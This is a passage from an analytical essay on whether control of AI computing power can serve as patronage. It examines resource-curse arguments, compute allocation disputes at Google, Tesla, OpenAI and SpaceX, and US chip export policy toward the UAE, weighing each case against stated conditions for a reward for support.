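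These results matter for patronage because a controller could favour her allies while giving everyone the same model. If her allies could run 250 attempts and others only one, the allies would in effect have a stronger system. A list of who had access to the model would not show this advantage.

### Income that does not depend on people's work

A controller can also sell compute and use the income to reward people who have no use for chips. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, for example, should reach $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the promised capacity, according to Sen. Once a data centre is running, it can earn such income with relatively few workers, much as an oil field does.

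Income of this kind can change how a government treats its people. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) studies *free resources*, mainly oil revenue and foreign aid, which a government receives without needing a productive population. It adds the threat of revolution to the selectorate model. Public goods such as a free press and freedom of assembly make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also help opponents organise. A leader who faces unrest can provide more of these goods to satisfy people or restrict them to make rebellion harder. Restricting them reduces her tax revenue, a loss that a leader with oil money can more easily afford.

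Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the idea on just over 100 countries between 1972 and 1994. They measured public goods with an index of civil liberties, radio ownership, general strikes and published tax data. Where unrest was growing and the winning coalition was very small, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10% of the economy reduced these goods by about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. The extra money had no significant effect where the coalition was large. In countries with fairly small coalitions and growing unrest, the same increase in oil exports also made governments slightly less democratic, shrinking the coalition by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

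The evidence that the effect of free resources depends on unrest is weaker. The theory predicts that free resources have no effect when unrest is declining, and in the main test the combined effect of oil and aid was not significant. But oil alone had a significant negative effect, slightly larger than the estimate for when unrest was growing. General strikes also counted both as a public good and as a sign of unrest, which makes the comparison less clear, although using a civil liberties rating alone gave similar results.

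### The intelligence curse

Many countries rich in oil or minerals have grown more slowly than countries without them, a pattern economists call the *resource curse*. Frankel (2026), in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, defines it as the harm that a booming commodity sector can do to a country's overall growth. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could have a similar effect. In their account, governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. If AI did most work more cheaply than people, spending on schools and wages would no longer bring a return. Governments would rely on taxes from AI companies, and ordinary people would lose much of their bargaining power.

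Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil because AI does not run out and could also replace soldiers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about taxation. Both works are mainly about neglect of the general population, not rewards for supporters. But a leader who no longer needs most people's work can spend less on them and more on herself and the few allies she still needs.

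Evidence from oil states gives this argument only partial support. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with the figures Drago and Laine quote for Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea earned about as much per person from natural resources and, like Oman, had kept a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s, yet its infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

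Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who explain such differences partly by the threat of revolt, which can push oil-rich autocrats to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can later withdraw what they conceded, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts less threatening. That is possible, but it relies on a prediction about AI rather than on the record of oil states. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also noted that measures of health did not depend strongly on free resources, so their study is better evidence that oil money threatens political freedom than that it leads rulers to neglect people's welfare.

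Readers on the forum LessWrong raised further objections to *The Intelligence Curse*. One argued that Norway and the Congo, which are often contrasted in writing on the resource curse, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The reply cited historical research on how a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions, which supports the general mechanism but not this particular comparison. Another reader thought that coups, propaganda and lobbying were more urgent dangers than slow economic change. Drago and Laine's side answered that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role, and agreed that propaganda is a separate problem that the essays mention only briefly. The point about coups is plausible, but a coup could also happen long before AI replaces most workers.

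### Where the comparison with oil fails

Chips lose value as they age, unlike oil, which can stay in the ground for decades and remain just as useful. Accountants commonly assume that an AI chip stays useful for six years, so a controller has to keep buying chips to maintain her pool. But the shortage has slowed the loss of value. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Old chips can therefore remain useful as rewards for longer than accountants assume.

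Most governments also depend on foreign suppliers for chips. An oil state may need foreign companies to extract its oil, but it owns the oil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the Saudi oil company Aramco with Nvidia. Nvidia promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should have its own AI infrastructure. Governments supply land and power for the data centres, and companies supply the technology. A ruler could reward allies with time in such a data centre, but she would still need Nvidia to sell her the next generation of chips and the US government to license their export.

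Finally, private companies own most AI chips, whereas oil states usually control their oil. The income from compute goes first to companies, and a government gets only what it can tax. The closest equivalent to an oil-rich ruler is therefore the head of a large technology company, but her creditors may limit how much compute she can give away. Nishball and colleagues expect AI-related debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029. Lenders to specialist cloud companies usually require a long contract with a financially strong customer or guarantor, and they want a project's cash income to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments. Chips committed to paying customers under these contracts can't be used to reward supporters. A company that buys chips with its own profits, as the biggest cloud companies mostly did until recently, has more freedom to give compute away.

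## Allocation and diversion by companies

A company's executives can divide whatever computing power they have not already promised to customers or lenders. No large AI company publishes its full procedure, but reporters have described much of how Google and OpenAI do it. The last column of the table is mostly inferred from who would see what.

| Step | Who usually decides | Who could notice a diversion |
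|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | The chief executive and finance chief, with the board's approval | Directors and investors, but they see total spending and not who uses the chips |
| Split between products and research | The chief executive and a few senior executives | The heads of divisions that lose capacity |
| Team quotas | Research executives | Teams that get less than they expected |
| Job priorities | Managers, and the engineers who run the cluster | People whose jobs wait longer, and anyone who reads the usage logs |
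| Overrides | A founder or chief executive | The staff who run the formal process, and the team that loses out |

### From the annual budget to the job queue

A company's budget determines how many chips it will be able to allocate. Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) puts its capital spending for 2026 at up to $205 billion. A board that approves such a sum would be unlikely to notice a favour to one ally, because a gift of 1,000 chips, worth about $24 million a year at recent rental prices, would be at most 0.1% of Google DeepMind's estimated capacity.

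Senior executives then split the capacity between paying customers, the company's own products and research. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's frontier research has first claim. EconoTimes notes that this can limit cloud sales in the short term. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), current and former employees say that researchers sometimes feel they lose out to paying customers. Both accounts may be true, because the research with first claim is probably work on Gemini, Google's flagship AI model, while more experimental projects compete with customers for what remains.

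OpenAI faces the same problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, says in an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company does not have enough computing power even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and AI that solves hard problems. With so little to spare, a division head who lost chips would notice at once, but would struggle to tell whether they were reassigned as a favour or because the company's strategy had changed.

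Research executives divide the research share among teams. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that research executives at OpenAI reviewed these budgets every quarter. Between reviews, teams could ask for extra "flex" compute, and executives approved or refused each request.

Google Brain, an AI laboratory that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, used an internal market instead. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, at a price that changed with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Such a market limits favouritism because managers no longer choose whose work runs once they have handed out the credits. Google still has a pool for individual researchers, but supply is tight whenever the company trains a large model, according to Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher who spoke to the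 Los Angeles Times.

Work within a quota can still be delayed, because the software that queues jobs on a cluster usually runs those with higher priority first. Dai said that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because of a large training run, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Someone who sets priorities could therefore help an ally by moving the ally's jobs up the queue, without changing anyone's quota. The logs would record the change, but few people would have a reason to read them.

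Finally, someone senior enough can overrule all of these decisions. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry that executives could use this power to direct compute to their own projects. The staff who run the formal process would know about an override, but they work for the person who made it.

### Google in 2026

Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes bypasses the company's formal allocation process to move computing power to projects he thinks are important, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Wall Street Journal in October 2026. The article, which Hindustan Times carried, also described two senior researchers who were unhappy with their share.

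One was Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024 after he left to start his own company. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute allocation in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. The article does not say who made the cut or that Brin had any part in it. The other was Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and then became its chairman. He reportedly expressed frustration that long-term research was getting too little compute.

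The Indian Express' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* reports that Hassabis gave up the leadership to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and that one source told Reuters Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. This could suggest a struggle between factions. Neither article says which projects gained from Brin's overrides, or that anyone promised Brin anything, so they don't establish that he moved chips to Kavukcuoglu's projects in return for Kavukcuoglu's support, which would be patronage.

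The business explanation is much better supported. Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI, especially in AI that writes software. In April, Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because the model trailed competitors in internal tests. If Brin believed that Gemini was losing, he would have had good reason to take chips from other research, even if he had no wish to reward anyone.

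Google's case clearly meets only one of the four conditions for a reward for support, discretion. Some teams must have gained from the overrides, but nobody has identified them as Brin's supporters or reported an exchange of chips for support. Strengthening Gemini is also one of the purposes of the company's chips, even if Hassabis was right that long-term research should have received more of them.

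Brin has little need to reward supporters, because he and his co-founder, Larry Page, have long held a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, through special shares. In the selectorate model, his winning coalition could be as small as two people.

Google has, however, offered compute in return for a form of loyalty. Anna Goldie, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Los Angeles Times that the company offered her more computing power to stay instead of leaving to found a start-up. Unlike the other cases, this offer was an explicit exchange. It still fails the test, because keeping a talented researcher serves the company's purpose and she owed her loyalty to an employer, not a particular leader. Goldie left anyway, and her company obtained about as much compute from outside sources as Google had offered.

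Leaders who control compute can also gain a following without any explicit bargain. The same article reports that access to chips influences which leaders researchers at Google DeepMind align themselves with. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, described a "carrot of compute and promo" for people at leading laboratories who work on language models, and a "stick" of having no chips for those who do not. Most employers steer their staff with incentives like these. The practice would become patronage only if a leader used it to gain personal backing, for example in a dispute with the board.

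### Tesla's chips and Elon Musk's other companies

Google's chips stayed within one company, but in December 2023 Elon Musk moved chips from Tesla, the publicly traded carmaker he runs, to X, the social media company he controls. CNBC revealed the move in June 2024 after seeing internal Nvidia emails. Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla* quotes the main memo, which described Musk as prioritising X over Tesla by redirecting 12,000 H100 chips. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 chips that X had ordered for January and June.

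Tesla therefore still received its chips, but CNBC calculated that the swap delayed more than $500 million worth of them by months. If the original chips were due in December, and half of the replacements came in January and half in June, the average delay was three and a half months, or about 31 million chip hours in total. Musk's AI company, xAI, probably benefited too, since it reportedly used spare capacity in X's data centres (Data Center Dynamics, *Elon Musk told Nvidia to ship thousands of GPUs reserved for Tesla*).

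Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. If so, the delay did Tesla little or no harm, and leaving scarce chips idle would have been wasteful. His account fits the state of Tesla's building work, since he said in June 2024 that the extension of its Texas factory, which would house 50,000 H100s, was only "almost complete".

Two details make Musk's explanation less convincing. Some of the replacement chips were due in January, months before the extension would be ready, so Tesla must have had other space for them or expected to store them. Tesla also had somewhere to run chips by April, when Musk said it was operating 35,000 H100s. Even if the swap made sense, Tesla gave up its place in a long queue to a company its chief executive controlled, and neither Fox Business nor Data Center Dynamics mentions any payment for it.

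Musk clearly had discretion and a conflict of interest. The swap departed from the purpose of Tesla's chips only if Tesla could have used them. At worst, it was self-dealing rather than a reward for supporters, since the companies that benefited were his own and no report names a supporter who received chips in exchange for backing him.

A month after the memo, Musk linked Tesla's AI work to shareholders' support, writing that he would prefer to build products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of the votes. This put pressure on all shareholders over future products, but it does not show that he moved the chips to gain votes.

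Tesla's investors learned of the swap about six months later, and only because someone showed a supplier's emails to a journalist. Senator Elizabeth Warren then cited CNBC's report in a letter to Tesla's board about Musk's conflicts of interest. On June 13, nine days after the report, a pension fund and two other shareholders filed a derivative suit, meaning that they sued on Tesla's behalf. They alleged that Musk breached his duties to Tesla by founding xAI, hiring Tesla's staff for it, using Tesla's data and diverting Tesla's chips, and that the directors failed to supervise him. Two other suits, filed shortly before, also accused Musk of breaching his duties, but the court's summaries of them don't mention chips.

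No court has ruled on whether the allegation is true. Hours after the shareholders filed the suit, Tesla's investors voted to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas and to require such suits to go to Texas courts. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) enforced that rule in April 2026 and dismissed all three cases. Converse's *Delaware Chancery Rejects "Race To The Courthouse"* (2026) explains that the court thought the case for enforcement was particularly strong because Tesla had announced the proposed rule before anyone sued. Musk and the directors deny wrongdoing. The Spokesman-Review's *Delaware judge accused of bias reassigns Musk cases* reports that they say Tesla has thrived under Musk, and that the shareholders want him to give up his stake in xAI.

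The shareholders appealed in May 2026 (Price, 2026, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*). In September they asked the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the cases in the state (Corso, 2026, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*). A&O Shearman's survey *Beyond DExit* (2026), dated 25 November, treats the dismissal as still in force.

If the appeal fails, the shareholders may have trouble suing in Texas, where a 2025 law lets companies require a minimum shareholding for derivative suits. In October 2026, a Texas judge held in a case about the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that Texas law decides who may sue on behalf of a Texas company, even over conduct from when it was incorporated in Delaware (Cooper, Hanft and Talarides, 2026, *Coinbase Ruling Showcases A Texas Reincorporation Benefit*). The Tesla suit could therefore end without any judge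 examining why the chips moved.

### OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it.

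About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, but their accounts agree with each other and with Leike's on the main point.

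It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording allowed very different schedules. If the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, 5 units a year, or just 1 or 2 a year until a large final instalment. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team which to expect. A later New Yorker investigation found that the team got 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That would break a promise of 20 units a year, but could be consistent with a schedule that left most of the compute to the end, at least until OpenAI disbanded the team.

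OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. Later in 2024, it wrote in a letter that it had always intended the commitment to apply to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still honouring it. The original announcement introduced the team and the 20% together, so the team's members had good reason to think the compute was for them. But if the company's reading is right, outsiders cannot tell from the team's share alone whether OpenAI kept its word. They would need compute figures for all its safety work and a definition of what counts as safety.

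The timing also raises the suspicion that the team's access to compute suffered because its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had opposed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board and voted in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never went back to work. Five sources said the team's difficulties with compute grew worse after this, but another said they had existed from the start.

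Retaliation could explain why the shortage grew worse, but not why it began. A simpler explanation is that the team lost out without Sutskever, who, the sources said, was its only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for compute. That would have happened even if nobody wanted to punish the team. OpenAI also needed compute to run a popular product and train new models. Kahn quotes nobody saying that executives refused the requests as punishment.

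Again, only discretion is clearly present. Nobody has said who got the compute that the team was refused, so there is no known supporter or exchange. The fourth condition may be met if OpenAI had set the compute aside for the team, but the company denies doing so. Even proven retaliation would fall outside the test, which covers only rewards. But the case suggests that a team's share can depend on its leader's standing in the company, and people who know this have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever controls the chips.

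### Leases and refusals between rivals

Musk's companies are also party to the largest known lease between competing AI developers. In May 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with xAI earlier in the year, agreed to rent Anthropic the full capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built to train its own model, Grok. The agreement, including an extension to a second site, gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, unless either company ended the deal early.

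The choice of customer was surprising because Musk had called Anthropic a threat to Western civilisation as recently as February. After the deal, he said that its senior staff had impressed him.

SpaceX had strong business reasons to set aside the quarrel. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg article, reports that SpaceX faced delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. That presumably made the site less useful for training Grok. SpaceX's AI division also lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). Anthropic's payments of $15 billion a year would be nearly five times that revenue, and SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public.

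SpaceX's lease of computing power to Anthropic is ordinary commerce. Musk could make or refuse the deal because he controlled SpaceX's board, and IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026) reports that nobody else could dismiss him. Anthropic benefited, but it was a competitor, not a supporter, and money is the only thing it is known to have given in return. The contract did help SpaceX impress investors, as any large customer's contract would. There was also no hidden change of purpose. Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors about the lease, said it still had enough capacity for its own models, and planned to sign similar contracts with others.

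The 90-day notice period gave SpaceX a possible means of pressure. Musk described the original agreement as a 180-day lease followed by that notice period, and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Under those terms, Anthropic could have lost the capacity as early as November 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the terms had changed by October, when Anthropic's filing described two agreements. Neither side could give notice on the first before January 2027 or on the second before March. After those dates, 90 days' notice was still enough to end either agreement, so Anthropic had gained several months of security but no guarantee of capacity until 2029. There is no report that SpaceX threatened to end the lease to get anything beyond payment.

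Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telephoned Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, to ask about computing capacity. Meta debated the request and decided not to supply chips for now, according to people familiar with the matter whom Hindustan Times cites. They gave no reason, but Meta competes with Anthropic and probably had little capacity to spare, since it has itself made a deal to use Google's chips.

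A refusal rewards a supporter only if the chips go to that supporter instead, and no report suggests that they did. Meta also had limited power over Anthropic because Anthropic had other suppliers. Verdict reports that Anthropic signed a $1.8 billion agreement with one of them, Akamai, in the same month as the SpaceX lease.

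## Government control over who gets chips and models

A foreign company that the US government turns down has few other suppliers to try, unlike Anthropic after Meta's refusal. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* that the real alternative to American AI chips is having none.

Congress let officials control exports to protect national security and advance foreign policy. Those aims are so broad that it can be hard to tell whether officials are using the controls to help the country's allies or to reward the president's friends.

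### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which exports of AI chips need a licence and who gets one. Whether an export needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to countries that raise security or missile concerns, or that are under an American arms embargo, as China is. The agency's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even for chips it keeps elsewhere.

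The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy about an export licence application. Officials start from a review policy, which sets how sceptical they should be. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason not to, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

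An exporter seeking a licence has to show that the sale will not reduce the chip production available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American tester has checked the chip, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Officials still have to judge whether the screening is good enough. They can also favour a buyer just by approving its licence sooner, because licences can take months and a data centre earns no money until it has chips.

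Some decisions about who gets chips need more officials to agree than others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that a committee of several departments can add a company to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that face extra restrictions, by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one. Any one department can therefore block a removal meant as a favour. It is easier for a company in the United Arab Emirates to get permission to buy chips without a licence. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text of a rule that BIS issued in July, the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

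Outsiders have little chance to object. BIS does not normally publish its decisions on individual licences, and the law exempted the UAE rule from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment.

### From country limits to the November 2026 rule

The Biden administration tried to settle many of these choices in advance. Its AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, required licences worldwide for the most powerful chips and sorted countries into tiers. It treated 18 countries most favourably and limited how many chips certain data-centre operators could receive in other countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The rule also covered the weights (the adjustable numbers) of advanced models.

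In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it in the meantime. The administration then left the rule formally in place for 18 months and withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, told Tom's Hardware that existing business continued but companies could not tell whether a country where they planned to build might suddenly face an embargo.

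Officials still exercised discretion under the diffusion rule when they chose its tiers, but outsiders can compare a decision with a published limit. Without such a limit, a government that wanted large numbers of chips had more reason to negotiate directly with the White House.

BIS finally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026, in a 132-page rule aimed at smuggling and rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this loophole to an October 2023 rule, which banned exports of chips to third countries "for" a Chinese company without stating whether renting counted. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI compute.

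Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the threshold equals roughly 200 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, or 800 of the older H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 advanced chips, probably because it counts a different Blackwell model. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

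To reduce smuggling, the rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but have to report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips manufactured abroad.

McGuire calls the rule real progress but points out that it does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could rent computing power in Northern Virginia. The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

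BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual because export controls are Commerce's job. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Such disagreement makes patronage harder, since a buyer who has won over one department may still be refused by another. But the rule also gives BIS more power over individual companies. BIS can tell a particular supplier that a shipment needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

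### The United Arab Emirates and World Liberty Financial

The most serious allegation that a government traded access to chips for money concerns the UAE. It centres on Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother. He also chairs G42, the UAE's main AI company, and MGX, a state-backed investment fund.

Tahnoon led a campaign for American chips during the last two years of the Biden administration, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. His efforts had limited success. The UAE got a small number of chips through a partnership with Microsoft, and G42 agreed to remove some Chinese technology, according to The Decoder's *NYT*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation.

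On January 16, 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that Trump and his sons had helped found the year before. Trump's son Eric signed the agreement. The buyer was to pay half upfront, of which $187 million would go to Trump family companies. Two of the buyer's executives, who also held senior posts at G42, got seats on World Liberty's five-member board. Hindustan Times' *Inside secret crypto deal between Abu Dhabi ‘Spy Sheikh’ and Trump-linked firm* summarises these details, which come from company documents that the Journal obtained. The public learned of the purchase only when the Journal revealed it in January 2026.

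Tahnoon visited the White House in March 2025, and the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In May, World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar. World Liberty could earn tens of millions of dollars a year on the money backing those tokens.

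About two weeks later, the Trump administration agreed to a framework that would give the UAE access to around 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42. Some National Security Council staff had wanted tighter limits because they feared the technology would reach China. Trump dismissed six of the council's staff after meeting the activist Laura Loomer, and his AI and cryptocurrency adviser, David Sacks, then took a central role in the negotiations. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, a Saudi company.

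The UAE lobbied against the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, but joined the fighting after Iranian drones attacked it. It carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began, its officials again asked the White House for better access to American technology. People familiar with the talks told the Journal that the White House received this request more warmly than earlier ones.

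At the end of June 2026, Trump's annual financial disclosure showed $263 million from selling part of World Liberty. The UAE purchase is the obvious source, although the cryptocurrency writer Molly White points out that the disclosure does not name the buyer. According to a letter to Trump published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), his relatives own 30% of one of the companies that sold the stake. Some of the $263 million may therefore belong to them, or the figure may already exclude their share. If the buyer paid the second half on the same terms as the first, the Trump companies received $374 million, and 70% of that is about $262 million.

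On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of close partners. The change allowed the Emirati government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The two companies have until April 6, 2027 to become American companies or apply for approval through the ordinary process. BIS also let eight American companies operating in the UAE, including Microsoft and OpenAI, buy the chips without a licence, and said it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX. Analysts told the Journal that the greater access could be worth billions of dollars.

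### Official denials and testimony

White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly told Fortune (2026) that neither Trump nor his family had ever engaged in a conflict of interest. Officials add that his children manage the trust that holds his assets, but he still benefits from its income. Geo News' *Trump reports over $1.4bn in income from crypto ventures* (2026) quotes a former acting head of the federal ethics office, who explained that the conflict-of-interest laws for executive branch employees do not apply to presidents. A sale that would break the rules for a Commerce official could therefore be legal for Trump.

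Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, said in Congress in July that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". She was questioning Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, who testified that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's relatives or World Liberty's executives. He called the agreement one of the administration's most significant achievements. His testimony is evidence against direct pressure on him from the family business, but it does not show whether Trump or other officials considered the purchase when they set the policy.

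Two of those officials had financial connections of their own. Trump's Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, supported the UAE's access to chips while he had an interest in World Liberty, which he had co-founded. Sacks needed an ethics waiver to work on policy because of his investments, and an Emirati fund that Tahnoon oversees had invested early in Sacks's venture capital firm. The White House replied that Witkoff was selling his interest and that Sacks had no financial stake in the chip deal.

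World Liberty says the alleged link to chips is false, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). In October 2026, a shareholder in a rival company sued Trump and World Liberty over the stake and the stablecoin purchase. He alleges that they broke the constitutional ban on presidents taking payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent. Mint's *Trump, crypto firm sued over $2 bn UAE-linked deals* reports that World Liberty called the claims "without merit". Nobody has proved them in court.

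### Three explanations for the UAE's access to chips

The facts are consistent with a reward to a military ally, private enrichment, and ordinary security and trade policy. More than one of these explanations may be true.

| | Reward to a military ally | Private enrichment | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What supports it | BIS cited the UAE's help in the war | Tahnoon's group paid the Trump family, and his companies later gained chips | A Saudi company got the same approval as G42 in 2025 |
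| What counts against it | The first chip agreement came before the war | No known message or witness connects the payment to the chips | BIS gave G42 and MGX special treatment |
| What further evidence would help | Whether other wartime partners got similar access | Communications about the stake among people negotiating the chip deal | Security assessments written before the decisions |

The military explanation is the best documented one for the July 2026 upgrade. BIS said it was upgrading the UAE in recognition of its status as a defence partner and its support for American security interests, including the operation against Iran. An American official also told the Journal that the UAE's decision to fight had shown it to be a reliable ally. But the war cannot explain why the administration agreed to supply chips in May 2025.

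The main possible explanations for that earlier decision are enrichment and ordinary policy. Tahnoon had wanted chips for years, which gave him a plausible motive for investing in World Liberty. The purchase's secrecy and timing add to the suspicion. However, the administration was also loosening controls on other countries and wanted American companies, rather than Chinese ones, to supply the world's AI. The UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain received equal approvals, yet no comparable Saudi purchase of World Liberty is known. This suggests that the UAE might have got many of its chips without the payment, although Trump's family also has business interests in Saudi Arabia.

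A purchase can also be suspicious even if the buyer received no favor in return. Paying $500 million for 49% values World Liberty at just over $1 billion. The purchase may have been a straightforward investment if independent investors would have paid a similar price at the time. If they would have paid much less, the difference looks more like a gift, and it matters what Tahnoon expected in return.

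The war does not fully explain some details of the July rule. BIS approved G42 in advance for nine months and promised favourable treatment to MGX. It could have rewarded the UAE by exempting its government and American companies from licences, while leaving G42 to apply like other Emirati companies. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, questioned whether the UAE's help against Iran showed that it could keep a data centre secure. There are innocent reasons for naming the two companies, since G42 is central to the country's AI plans and intends to become mostly American-owned. But Tahnoon chairs both, so investigators would want to know who proposed these provisions.

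Two of the four conditions for a reward for support are clearly met, since officials had discretion and Tahnoon's companies benefited. Whether the other two are met depends on why officials granted the chips. If BIS granted them in return for military help, the exchange was fairly open, but it served the foreign policy purpose of export controls, so it was diplomacy and not diversion. If officials granted them because of the payment to Trump's family, both conditions would be met, but there is no direct evidence of this.

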